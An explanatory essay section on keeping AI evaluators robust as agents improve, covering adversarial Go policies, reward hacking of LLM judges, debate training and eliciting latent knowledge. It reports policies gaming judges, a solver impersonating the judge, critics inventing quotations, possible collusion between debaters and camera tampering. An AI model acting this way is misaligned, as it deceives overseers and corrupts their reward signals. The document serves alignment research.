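In an older example, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. KataGo stayed frozen, as Ruth's human model does. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

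The attacker is bad enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo into a position where a large ring of its stones can be captured, a danger that people can easily learn to avoid. KataGo did better when it could examine more positions before each move, but it still lost 72% of the games at ten million positions per move.

A single rating for each player can't describe this. Amateurs beat the attacker and KataGo beats amateurs, so Elo ratings would put KataGo far above the attacker and imply that it almost always wins. Engels and colleagues' formula has the same limitation. It rates models separately as overseers and attackers, which allows for a model that is better in one role, but not for an attacker that has learned one particular overseer's weaknesses.

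*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against such attacks. One added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But after the attacker was trained further, with 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, it won 92% of games using a slight variant of its old strategy.

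For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A final attacker, trained with 26% of the defended program's computing power, still won 90% of games, though only 42% when the program searched much more deeply. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. That program lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it.

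These defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence, but only 4% when that program examined eight times as many positions per move. Resisting any fixed attack was fairly easy, but the defences failed against attackers that could keep training after the defence was in place, as Ruth's assistant does against a frozen human model.

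KataGo is only a partial parallel to a human model. It has to choose moves, while a human model only has to score finished plans, and the attackers used KataGo's own network to plan ahead. Go is also an easier setting for a defender in some ways, since the rules limit what an attacker can do and KataGo trained entirely by playing a strong opponent, itself. Its blind spot survived that training because ordinary play didn't expose it.

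### Average skill and robustness under search

KataGo's average skill is superhuman, but its robustness under search is poor. An evaluator's average skill is how closely its scores match the true values of typical outputs. Its robustness under search is how good the output an agent chooses still is after the agent has searched hard for a high score.

Two human models from the earlier best-of-N calculations show how far apart these can be. One has random errors as large as the differences in value between drafts, and the other overrates only the one draft in 10,000 that contains a certain phrase:

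| Human model | Correlation with true value on ordinary drafts | Value of the winner among 100 drafts | Value of the winner among 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors everywhere | 0.71 | 1.77 | 2.72 |
| Perfect except for the phrase | 0.98 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The second model would almost certainly do better in a test on a few hundred of Ruth's old ratings. It is also the better choice if the assistant writes 100 drafts, but the worse one if it writes 10,000.

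Lyu and colleagues found something similar with two of the maths judges they tested. One was a fine-tuned version of the other and was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. But it accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, while the original judge did so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in one. The researchers had taught the policies to produce such answers occasionally, which made the weakness easier to find.

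Liu and colleagues' judges also show how little a test on fixed outputs can reveal. A 14B judge that didn't reason agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained against the 14B judge got low scores from gpt-oss-120b, while training against the 4B judge produced the policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that in the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*, agents that were closely matched against each other ended up 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The paper trained each agent only once.

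In Wang's experiment, by contrast, a judge's accuracy before the policies were trained did predict how deeply they could fool it. This is probably because the exploits were mostly ordinary mistakes. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. In one, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the 7B judge accepted it. Such mistakes were already common before training, so the AUC measured how well each judge caught them. A lone brace hardly ever appears among ordinary answers, so a judge can have high accuracy and still accept it.

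Even in Wang's experiment, accuracy was only a rough guide to the depth of hacking. Judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the three families had fairly similar AUCs on the 0.5B policy's answers, between 0.83 and 0.89, but the depth of hacking ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. Wang also screened eight other statistics as predictors of hacking and tested the best one on three new judges. It did no better than the AUC, though three judges are too few to rule out that it is a better predictor.

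Tseng and colleagues suggest a more direct measure, the computing power needed to train an attacker that wins. For a human model, this would be the amount of search an agent needs to find bad outputs that get high scores. Yudkowsky's remark that human judgement can withstand only a certain intensity of search concerns the same quantity.

The objection holds if "more capable than the human model" means that the agent can search hard enough to exploit the human model's errors. It doesn't hold in general if the phrase compares knowledge or benchmark scores, since an 8B policy can fool GPT-4.1 and a program that loses to amateurs can beat KataGo. The agent's ability still matters because it affects which outputs come up during the search and how soon. The evaluator's general ability matters insofar as it removes errors the search would otherwise reach, as it seems to have done for the larger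 judges in the experiments by Wang and by Liu and colleagues. But a human model with more general ability than the agent can still be easy to exploit, and a less able one can be adequate if the agent's search doesn't reach its errors.

The human model's agreement with Ruth's past ratings measures only its average skill. To measure its robustness, developers could train a spare assistant against it for at least as long as they plan to train the real one, and then ask Ruth to rate the plans with the highest predicted marks. If she rates them much lower than predicted, the human model isn't robust to that much search. If she agrees with the marks, the human model could still be wrong about plans that the spare assistant couldn't find or flaws that Ruth can't see. Developers would have to repeat the test for a more capable assistant, because it might find other plans.

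## Scaling the evaluator together with the agent

If a more capable assistant will eventually find the errors in a frozen human model, developers could update the human model during training. They would train the assistant for a while, improve the human model, train the assistant against the improved version, and repeat. Each version of the human model would then only have to withstand search by the assistant of its own stage, for as long as that stage lasted, rather than unlimited search.

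The experiments with larger judges partly support this reply, because a larger judge usually delayed reward hacking. But those judges stayed fixed during training, whereas the reply depends on the evaluator staying ahead of the agent at every stage. Also, if developers use the old human model to help label training data for the new one, the new one learns the old one's mistakes.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

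The evaluator might stay ahead of the agent because checking work is often easier than producing it. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it may take an hour. Ruth may be unable to schedule the move herself and still notice that the plan has one van in two places at once. If the same is true of AI systems, an evaluator about as capable as the agent would have a comfortable lead.

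Alex Turner, who wrote the parable of evaluation-child with Garrett Baker, rejected this reply in 2022. He argued that checking an output is no longer easier than producing it once the producer knows how the evaluator works and designs the output to defeat the check. He suspected that a human-level evaluator couldn't withstand a human-level agent. He argued that making both more intelligent wouldn't help, because the smarter agent would also understand the smarter evaluator better. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter.

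These percentages are Turner's personal estimates. The Go experiments fit them, since KataGo was a far better player than its attackers and still lost after nine rounds of defensive training. But "secure" is a stricter standard than Ruth needs, because her human model only has to hold up against the plans her assistant finds during a training run of limited length. Turner expects little trouble when an agent can choose only among a few actions, such as which of three removal firms to hire. His argument also concerns agents that want high evaluations, and Ruth's assistant may not want them.

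### How much better the evaluator has to become

If errors are normally distributed, the evaluator needs to improve surprisingly little. With 100 drafts and an error spread $s$ of 1, the winner's error averages 1.77. Suppose a more capable assistant searches as effectively as if it had written 10,000 drafts, which raises the expected maximum $m$ from 2.51 to 3.85. To hold the winner's error at 1.77, the new spread must satisfy

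$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}} = \frac{1.77}{3.85} \approx 0.46.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $s^2$, whose positive solution is about 0.58, so $s$ has to fall from 1 to about 0.76. The same calculation for a million drafts gives 0.66.

| Drafts | Spread that keeps the winner's error at 1.77 | Correlation between score and value | Winner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
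| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 3.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 4.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in search requires a smaller improvement than the one before, and Ruth gets much better plans along the way.

A more capable assistant may write plans that are harder to score, which the calculation leaves out. If the old human model's errors have a spread of 2 on the new plans, the improved model has to reduce that to 0.76, which cuts the error variance to about a seventh. The calculation also assumes that no errors are both rare and very large, like the 20 points that the phrase adds to a draft's score. A draft with that phrase would still win even if the human model became more accurate on all the other drafts.

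### Predicting Ruth better doesn't improve her judgment

The spread $s$ includes both the human model's errors in predicting Ruth and Ruth's own mistakes, and scaling up the human model reduces only the prediction errors. If the two kinds of error are independent, their variances add up to $s^2$, so $s$ can't fall below the standard deviation of Ruth's own mistakes. This limits how far the evaluator can keep up with the agent.

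If each kind of error accounts for half of the variance when $s = 1$, a human model that predicted Ruth perfectly would have a spread of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, which is low enough for 10,000 drafts but not for a million. If Ruth's own mistakes account for 60% of the variance, a perfect model has a spread of 0.77, which is slightly too high even for 10,000. Once the model predicts Ruth perfectly, simulating her better can't reduce the spread any further, but the assistant can keep improving.

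A larger model might know about gas inspections even though Ruth doesn't, but it is trained to predict her mark. If it lowered the oven plan's mark because of the inspection, its prediction would be wrong, and training would correct that. Its extra knowledge would therefore mainly help it predict her mistakes more accurately.

Developers could change what the model predicts, for instance by training it on marks people gave after their moves, once they knew how the weekend had gone. Those marks would reflect a missed inspection, but they arrive slowly, and only for plans that somebody carried out. Evidence about judges that assess whether an answer is true applies only partly to human models, because a better model of Ruth may reproduce her mistakes more accurately.

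### When the evaluator doesn't know how the work was done

An evaluator can be smarter than the agent and still lack something that the agent knows about its own output. Alignment researchers call the problem of giving the evaluator this knowledge informed oversight. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes an overseer $B$ that wants outputs $y$ with a high value $U(y)$ and rewards the agent $A$ with $B(y)$. If $A$ can't predict where $B(y)$ differs from $U(y)$, its best way to raise its reward is to raise $U(y)$. The reward scheme fails when $A$ can predict some of $B$'s errors, which is possible even if $B$ is smarter, because $A$ may have had thoughts while choosing $y$ that $B$ never had.

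In one of jessicat's examples, an agent must submit part of a solution to a Sudoku that has several solutions. The agent solves the whole puzzle and submits some of the numbers. The overseer can also solve the puzzle but will probably find a different solution, so it can't easily tell whether the agent's numbers belong to any valid one.

A one-way function such as SHA-256 makes the difficulty clearer. It turns any text into a string of digits from which the text is practically impossible to recover. Suppose the overseer wants strings that come from texts starting with 111. The agent can easily pick such a text and compute its string. The overseer sees only the string, which looks like any other, so it can't tell which strings to reward. The co-scaling reply depends on checking being easier than producing, but in this case it is much harder.

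Ruth could face the same problem with a single claim in the plan, that the landlord has agreed to hand over the keys on Friday. The assistant's records show whether it asked the landlord or made this up. A human model that reads only the plan can't tell which, however large the model is.

The human model could give low marks to anything it can't verify, but an honest assistant would then lose marks for a real agreement with the landlord and for methods that work for reasons it can't easily explain. Another remedy is to let the evaluator see the agent's reasoning as well as its output, but as jessicat points out, the evaluator then has to understand something about how the agent thinks. Even that might not be enough, because if training reinforced a habit that happens to trigger an error in the evaluator, the agent's reasoning may contain no plan to deceive anybody.

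### Retraining the evaluator on the agent's latest outputs

The most direct way to keep an evaluator up to date is to collect the agent's recent outputs, have a more trusted source label them, and retrain the evaluator on those labels before the agent continues. The new data then cover the kinds of output the agent now writes. If the assistant had started to write forty-page plans, for example, the human model's new data would include them.

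*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a version for evaluators that score answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The rubric stays fixed within each stage of training. At the end of a stage, the procedure shifts weight toward the groups of criteria that the policy fails more often and clarifies ambiguous criteria without changing their core meaning. The reward also limits credit for criteria that an answer mentions but doesn't support with evidence. Training prompts come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact, so the policy can't do well by ignoring the facts. In Ruth's case, the gas inspector might come on Friday in one prompt and on Wednesday in the other. A plan that ran the ovens on Monday would suit only one of them, but the score would reflect this only if the rubric had a criterion about inspections.

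Developers can also look for exploits before the real agent finds them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train one model, the hacker, to search a frozen reward model for weaknesses. Another model, the auditor, learns to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others. However, a hacker that learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although it got no direct reward for sycophancy. If an evaluator falls behind the agent on one task, the agent could therefore learn to misbehave on others too.

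Retraining a human model requires new ratings from Ruth, which removes part of the protection that freezing the model provided. If she rates the assistant's latest plans every month, those plans can gradually change what she likes, and the next human model will learn her changed taste. Updating the model only occasionally would give the assistant fewer chances to influence her, but more time to search for flaws in each version. The new ratings will also repeat any mistakes Ruth still makes, such as overlooking the inspection.

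The order of the updates is also a problem. However often developers retrain the human model, the last stretch of the assistant's training uses a version that they won't correct before deployment. The Go defences failed in the same situation.

### Spending more computation on judging

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between improving a model that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that evaluates them. They first collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to match these scores. But a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses, and a "meta-verifier" learned from these scores to check whether the reported flaws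 were real. After Shao and colleagues added the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, while the verifier's proof scores stayed equally accurate.

The proof writer then trained with the verifier's scores as its reward. It also had to assess its own proof, and it earned more for admitting a mistake than for wrongly claiming success. As the writer improved, it produced proofs that the verifier could misjudge in a single reading. Shao and colleagues used these proofs to train the next verifier. To label them without mathematicians, they used more computation:

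1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof counts as correct. In all other cases, Shao and colleagues discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

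This procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks. The evaluator also gained directly from the agent's progress, because from the second round on, each verifier started from a model that combined the proving and checking skills of the previous round.

For the hardest problems, the finished system wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had gone by. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's own scores.

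The project shows that an agent can become very good at a hard task while training against an evaluator that improves with it. The results include no run that kept the first verifier throughout, so we can't tell from them how much updating the verifier contributed.

Repeated checking works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If the verifier can't detect that kind of flaw at all, all 64 will miss it every time. The labelling procedure then marks the proof as correct, which trains the next verifier to accept others like it. Running a human model 64 times has the same limit. It averages out random variation in the predicted marks, but if every run predicts that Ruth will overlook the inspection, the average will still be a nine.

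### Updating the critic during training

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, updated the evaluator continuously when it trained its language model Kimi K2 in 2025. For tasks without an answer key, such as creative writing, K2 acted as its own critic. It compared pairs of its answers using written rubrics, some of which Moonshot designed to prevent reward hacking. K2 also trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, and Moonshot used those results to keep updating the critic. Moonshot reasoned that learning from objective results would also improve the critic's subjective judgments. Because the critic learns from K2's current outputs, it should also keep up as K2 changes.

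This seems plausible for mistakes in reasoning. A critic that has learned to catch wrong sums in maths answers may also detect that the costs in Ruth's plan don't add up. It is less plausible for taste, because training on maths problems wouldn't correct a critic's tendency to overrate compliments. If one model fills both roles, the agent can't become more capable overall than its critic, but the critic is likely to share the agent's blind spots.

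### Letting the agent help the judge

Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen and gave it help that improved with the agent. Their method is a form of debate, a 2018 proposal to train AI systems by having them argue in front of a judge. A single policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays two roles. As the solver, it writes a solution to a competition maths problem. As the critic, it argues against that solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Both roles train the same network, so the critic improves along with the solver.

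In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also declined, and because accuracy fell, stricter selection among good answers can't fully explain that decline. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

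With the critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. These were the peaks on problems that the policy hadn't trained on:

| Training method | Peak accuracy | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider debate's stable accuracy more important than the two extra points at its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when the baseline has peaked, so they would probably train past that point.

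Some of the stability could come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by three quarters for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. These changes might have postponed the hacking. But when they matched earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other, neither role seemed to improve much after about 40% of the run, and accuracy still didn't collapse. Slower learning also doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

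Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The solver hacked the weaker judge faster, with or without a critic. Adding a round in which the solver answers the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness, and accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a single critique. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, they found no benefit from the extra round.

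Debate helped only when the critic trained alongside the solver. In preliminary experiments, frozen critics did no better than the baseline. This supports the co-scaling reply, though here the critic, rather than the judge, has to improve along with the solver.

The critic can also exploit the judge. Without word limits, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. But a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Even with word limits, critics quibbled over the wording of problems, and against the weakened judge they invented quotations from the solution.

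Informed oversight needs the agent's knowledge to reach the evaluator, but even a critic that knows the truth may not convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver frozen and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well, but when it was trained to convince the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or the judge rarely changed its mind.

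Exploits of the judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, policies rewarded for correct answers lost much of their gain on unseen problems, while policies rewarded by the judge lost less of their reward. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors across problems that require different mathematics. If so, an evaluator that falls behind on a few kinds of task may be exploitable on many more.

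In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless developers add something to prevent it. This is close to Turner's view of evaluators, but they think debate could prevent the exploitation. Developers keep only the solver's first answer at deployment, so it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as its attacks improve the solver's answers.

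A critic could warn Ruth that the ovens need an inspection, which a larger simulation of her can't do. The human model could then predict the mark she would give after reading the warning, just as it could if the assistant had explained the inspection in the plan. But if she tends to believe any confident warning, an accurate model of her will reward critics that invent problems.

### Other results on debate

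Another group trained debaters on maths problems at about the same time and reached a different result. Its solver and critic were a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The solver's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one. But in a version with four turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the solver at first and attacked only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

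These results come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which they think led the other group to restrict its reasoning artificially. The findings about the critics conflict less than they seem to, because Kenton and colleagues' critics also overwhelmed the judge before the critics had word limits. But the solver's accuracy rose in one experiment and collapsed in the other. A harsh critic might do little harm as long as correct solutions still get somewhat higher rewards than wrong ones, but the solver has little to learn from once the judge rejects nearly everything.

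Earlier attempts to train debaters had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on questions about long texts. The debaters were assigned sides, so they sometimes had to defend a wrong answer. This setup tests whether debate helps a judge choose between two answers, but not whether it makes a solver write better ones. According to the paper, more capable debaters should lead to more accurate verdicts only if their skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them.

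*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined when a critic not trained for debate helps a judge. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The judge's general capability didn't predict whether debate would help. However, the two conditions are hard to separate from broader differences in ability, because one task was much harder than the other. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post on the same work, found no benefit from rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals helped with their weakened judge, but their critics were trained to win, which gives a solver more false claims to answer.

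Guan and Hou report a less favourable result in *When Debate Fails*. They trained language models in a related game between provers and an estimator, using tasks that required reasoning over long texts and had answers they could check. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions. Debate also assumes that both players try to win, but two copies of a misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to start debate training with models that don't yet collude.

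### The costs

Keeping the evaluator ahead of the agent makes training take more compute. Debate needed more steps than the baseline to reach its peak. Using one network as both solver and critic can make the two roles interfere with each other's learning, while separate networks would double the memory needed. Repeated checking multiplies the compute needed for every score. If scoring a plan takes ten times as much compute as writing one, developers who want to use no more compute on scoring than on writing can score only one plan in ten.

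Ruth's time is still the scarcest resource for a human model. Shao and colleagues could eventually replace their mathematicians because repeated checks agreed well with expert judgment about proofs. A similar procedure could flag arithmetic mistakes or clashing deliveries in Ruth's new plans, but only Ruth can say whether she would rather close for two days or pay for a second van. The more the assistant's plans differ from those she has already rated, the more often developers would have to ask her.

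## Judging with the agent's own knowledge of the world

The human model gives the oven plan a nine because Ruth doesn't know about the gas inspection. The assistant does know about it, so another reply to the objection is to let the evaluator use the assistant's knowledge when scoring a plan. An evaluator with all of the agent's knowledge could correct any error the agent could foresee. The agent would then have no private knowledge to exploit, however capable it became.

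Whether this works depends on how the knowledge gets into the score. Suppose the assistant foresees that the inspector will arrive on Wednesday, find the ovens already in use and close the shop for two weeks. Three designs handle this plan differently:

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Mark for the oven plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prediction | A proposed action and everything the assistant knows about Ruth | The rating Ruth would give the action | Nine |
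| Consequence scoring | The plan goes into the assistant's world model, and the predicted consequences go into the human model | The mark Ruth would give those consequences | Low, if the prediction shows the closure |
| Self-judging | The plan goes back into the network that wrote it, with a question about its quality | The network's own verdict | Low, if the network uses what it knows |

### Predicting what Ruth would approve of

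Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, contrasts this with an agent that plans ahead to win as much approval as possible, and so has a reason to manipulate the overseer. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains that the approval-directed agent estimates the approval of the overseer as she is now. If Ruth's assistant considers wearing her down until she approves of everything, it gives the plan a low rating because Ruth would hate the idea now, even if the plan would succeed. Byrnes thinks people sometimes make decisions this way. For example, a man who admires an honest friend may refuse to win the friend's respect with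 a lie, because he imagines what the friend would think of the lie.

The oven plan still gets a nine, because the assistant is predicting Ruth's rating and she doesn't know about the inspection. Christiano accepted a limit of this kind, and expected such an agent's decisions to be only as good as the less able of the agent and its overseer. Byrnes counts it as one of two open problems, since an AI that invents new technology would consider plans described in terms its supervisor has never heard. The agent also considers far more plans than anyone could rate, so it needs a learned stand-in for the supervisor. The other problem is that the stand-in's ratings can differ from the real person's, which is the prediction error $M - H$ again.

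It might help for the assistant to predict what Ruth would say after considering the plan "at length". If it predicts her view after an afternoon of reading about bakery regulations, the prediction could include the inspection. But Ruth hasn't done that reading, so her existing ratings can't confirm the prediction. Longer reflection would uncover more, though Christiano worried that very long reflection might change what a person cares about.

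The agent can also overestimate what its overseer knows. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Ratings that reflect how bad each outcome is would prevent this. If a safe crossing earned 1, a collapse −1,000 and a detour 0.9, the expected rating for crossing would be about −9, so the agent would take the detour.

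### Scoring predicted consequences

In the consequence-scoring design, the assistant's world model predicts what the plan would lead to, and the human model scores only the predicted outcome. Ruth can dislike a two-week closure without knowing about inspections, so if the prediction shows the closure, the plan might get a two and lose to one that waits for the inspector. This design can therefore remove the part of Ruth's own error, $H - V$, that comes from failing to foresee what will happen.

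It works only if the harm appears in the prediction in a form Ruth would recognize. Suppose a different plan includes a forged inspection certificate, and one of the ovens leaks a little carbon monoxide. A prediction of what Ruth would see shows a busy shop with a certificate on the wall, and the human model gives it a ten.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this failure with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage scores well. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool them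 all.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since it could hardly predict a tampered camera's footage otherwise. They therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" An honest reporter would let the human model learn about the carbon monoxide. The problem of training an honest reporter is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

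### Reporters that answer as a person would

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that the reporter also answers honestly in harder cases. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. The two give identical answers in the simple cases. But if people mislabel any of the cases, the human simulator fits the training data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

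A direct translator would report the leak if asked about the leaking oven, while a human simulator would say the oven is fine. Developers who ended up with a human simulator would have added a second model of a person who doesn't know about the leak.

Demski described a related problem three years earlier, for a classifier that learns a goal from labelled states of an AI's world model. If people label examples of building bridges, the category "situations these people labelled as bridge-building" fits the labels at least as well as "building bridges" does. More examples don't help, because people have to label those too. Demski suggests also asking people about made-up worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, but the AI's world model would then have to be explained in terms those people understand.

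Christiano and colleagues look for training strategies that work in the worst case, so they reject a strategy as soon as they find a plausible way for it to fail. They consider three ways of getting better training data:

- A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage. This person knows which software flaw the plan exploited, while an observer might be thinking about other flaws. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would therefore make mistakes. But one that simulates an extremely careful observer, who checks every flaw a person could think of, would pass. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.
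- AI assistants help people learn more about the world before they label anything. Even if methods such as debate make these assistants perfectly honest, training a network may be a much cheaper way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than research that people can follow. The predictor could then know things that people can't learn at a reasonable cost.
- A search finds the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The best picture might have no place for concepts like "diamond" and "robber", so people couldn't use it to answer the questions they care about.

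The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could get this reward by using that state as a random seed to pick among the possibilities that a person would think consistent with the footage. Its answers would then vary more without being any better informed.

These counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a human simulator. Ruth's developers might accept a method that usually gives an honest reporter. But they would have trouble telling whether training had produced one, because an honest reporter and a human simulator differ only on questions that people can't answer correctly.

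### Work on ELK since 2021

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two results about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Both concern fully capable agents, meaning those that earn the highest possible reward under any change in their circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent says what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that says what the evaluator would believe, as long as the method doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another.

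The result about mistakes in training is more worrying for Ruth, because her mistakes are often predictable. The other result shows only that an honest agent isn't guaranteed, not how likely one is. It also doesn't cover training that happens to favour honest agents, or methods that inspect the network's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't consider the case where the agent has no concept of a diamond.

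In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model during training how unreliable its evaluator is. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct, and it also earned some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers later described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which they had never done in training, the model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without these descriptions. Three of the nine training runs showed no real improvement.

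In a test of political even-handedness, the model scored 82.0% before it was trained on slanted articles. After that training, it scored 49.8% without the same method and 64.8% with it, so the method undid part of the damage. Ruth's developers could label each of her ratings with how much she knew at the time, then ask for the rating she would give if she knew everything. The experiments don't show whether a model could extrapolate to knowledge that none of its raters ever had.

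Researchers have also tried to read an agent's knowledge directly from its network. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, with tests that include recovering secret words from models trained to hide them. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks for such readers can be solved from the monitored model's conversations alone, and that the readers often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. A reader that does this resembles the human simulator, because its answer sounds right but doesn't come from what the agent knows. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned readers can also have blind spots for particular concepts.

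Asking the agent directly may work better as models improve. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared a single stated probability with a belief inferred from many of a model's responses. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the other responses, and for weak models it had much less. But training that rewards a model for answers people like may change its answers. A model may also fail to act on knowledge it can state. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) includes cases in which a model navigating a simple grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway.

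### Mistakes in the world model

If elicitation worked perfectly, the evaluator would know everything the assistant knows, but it would also share the assistant's false beliefs. For example, if the assistant wrongly expects the inspector on Sunday because its calendar is out of date, the plan to start the ovens on Monday will look fine to both of them.

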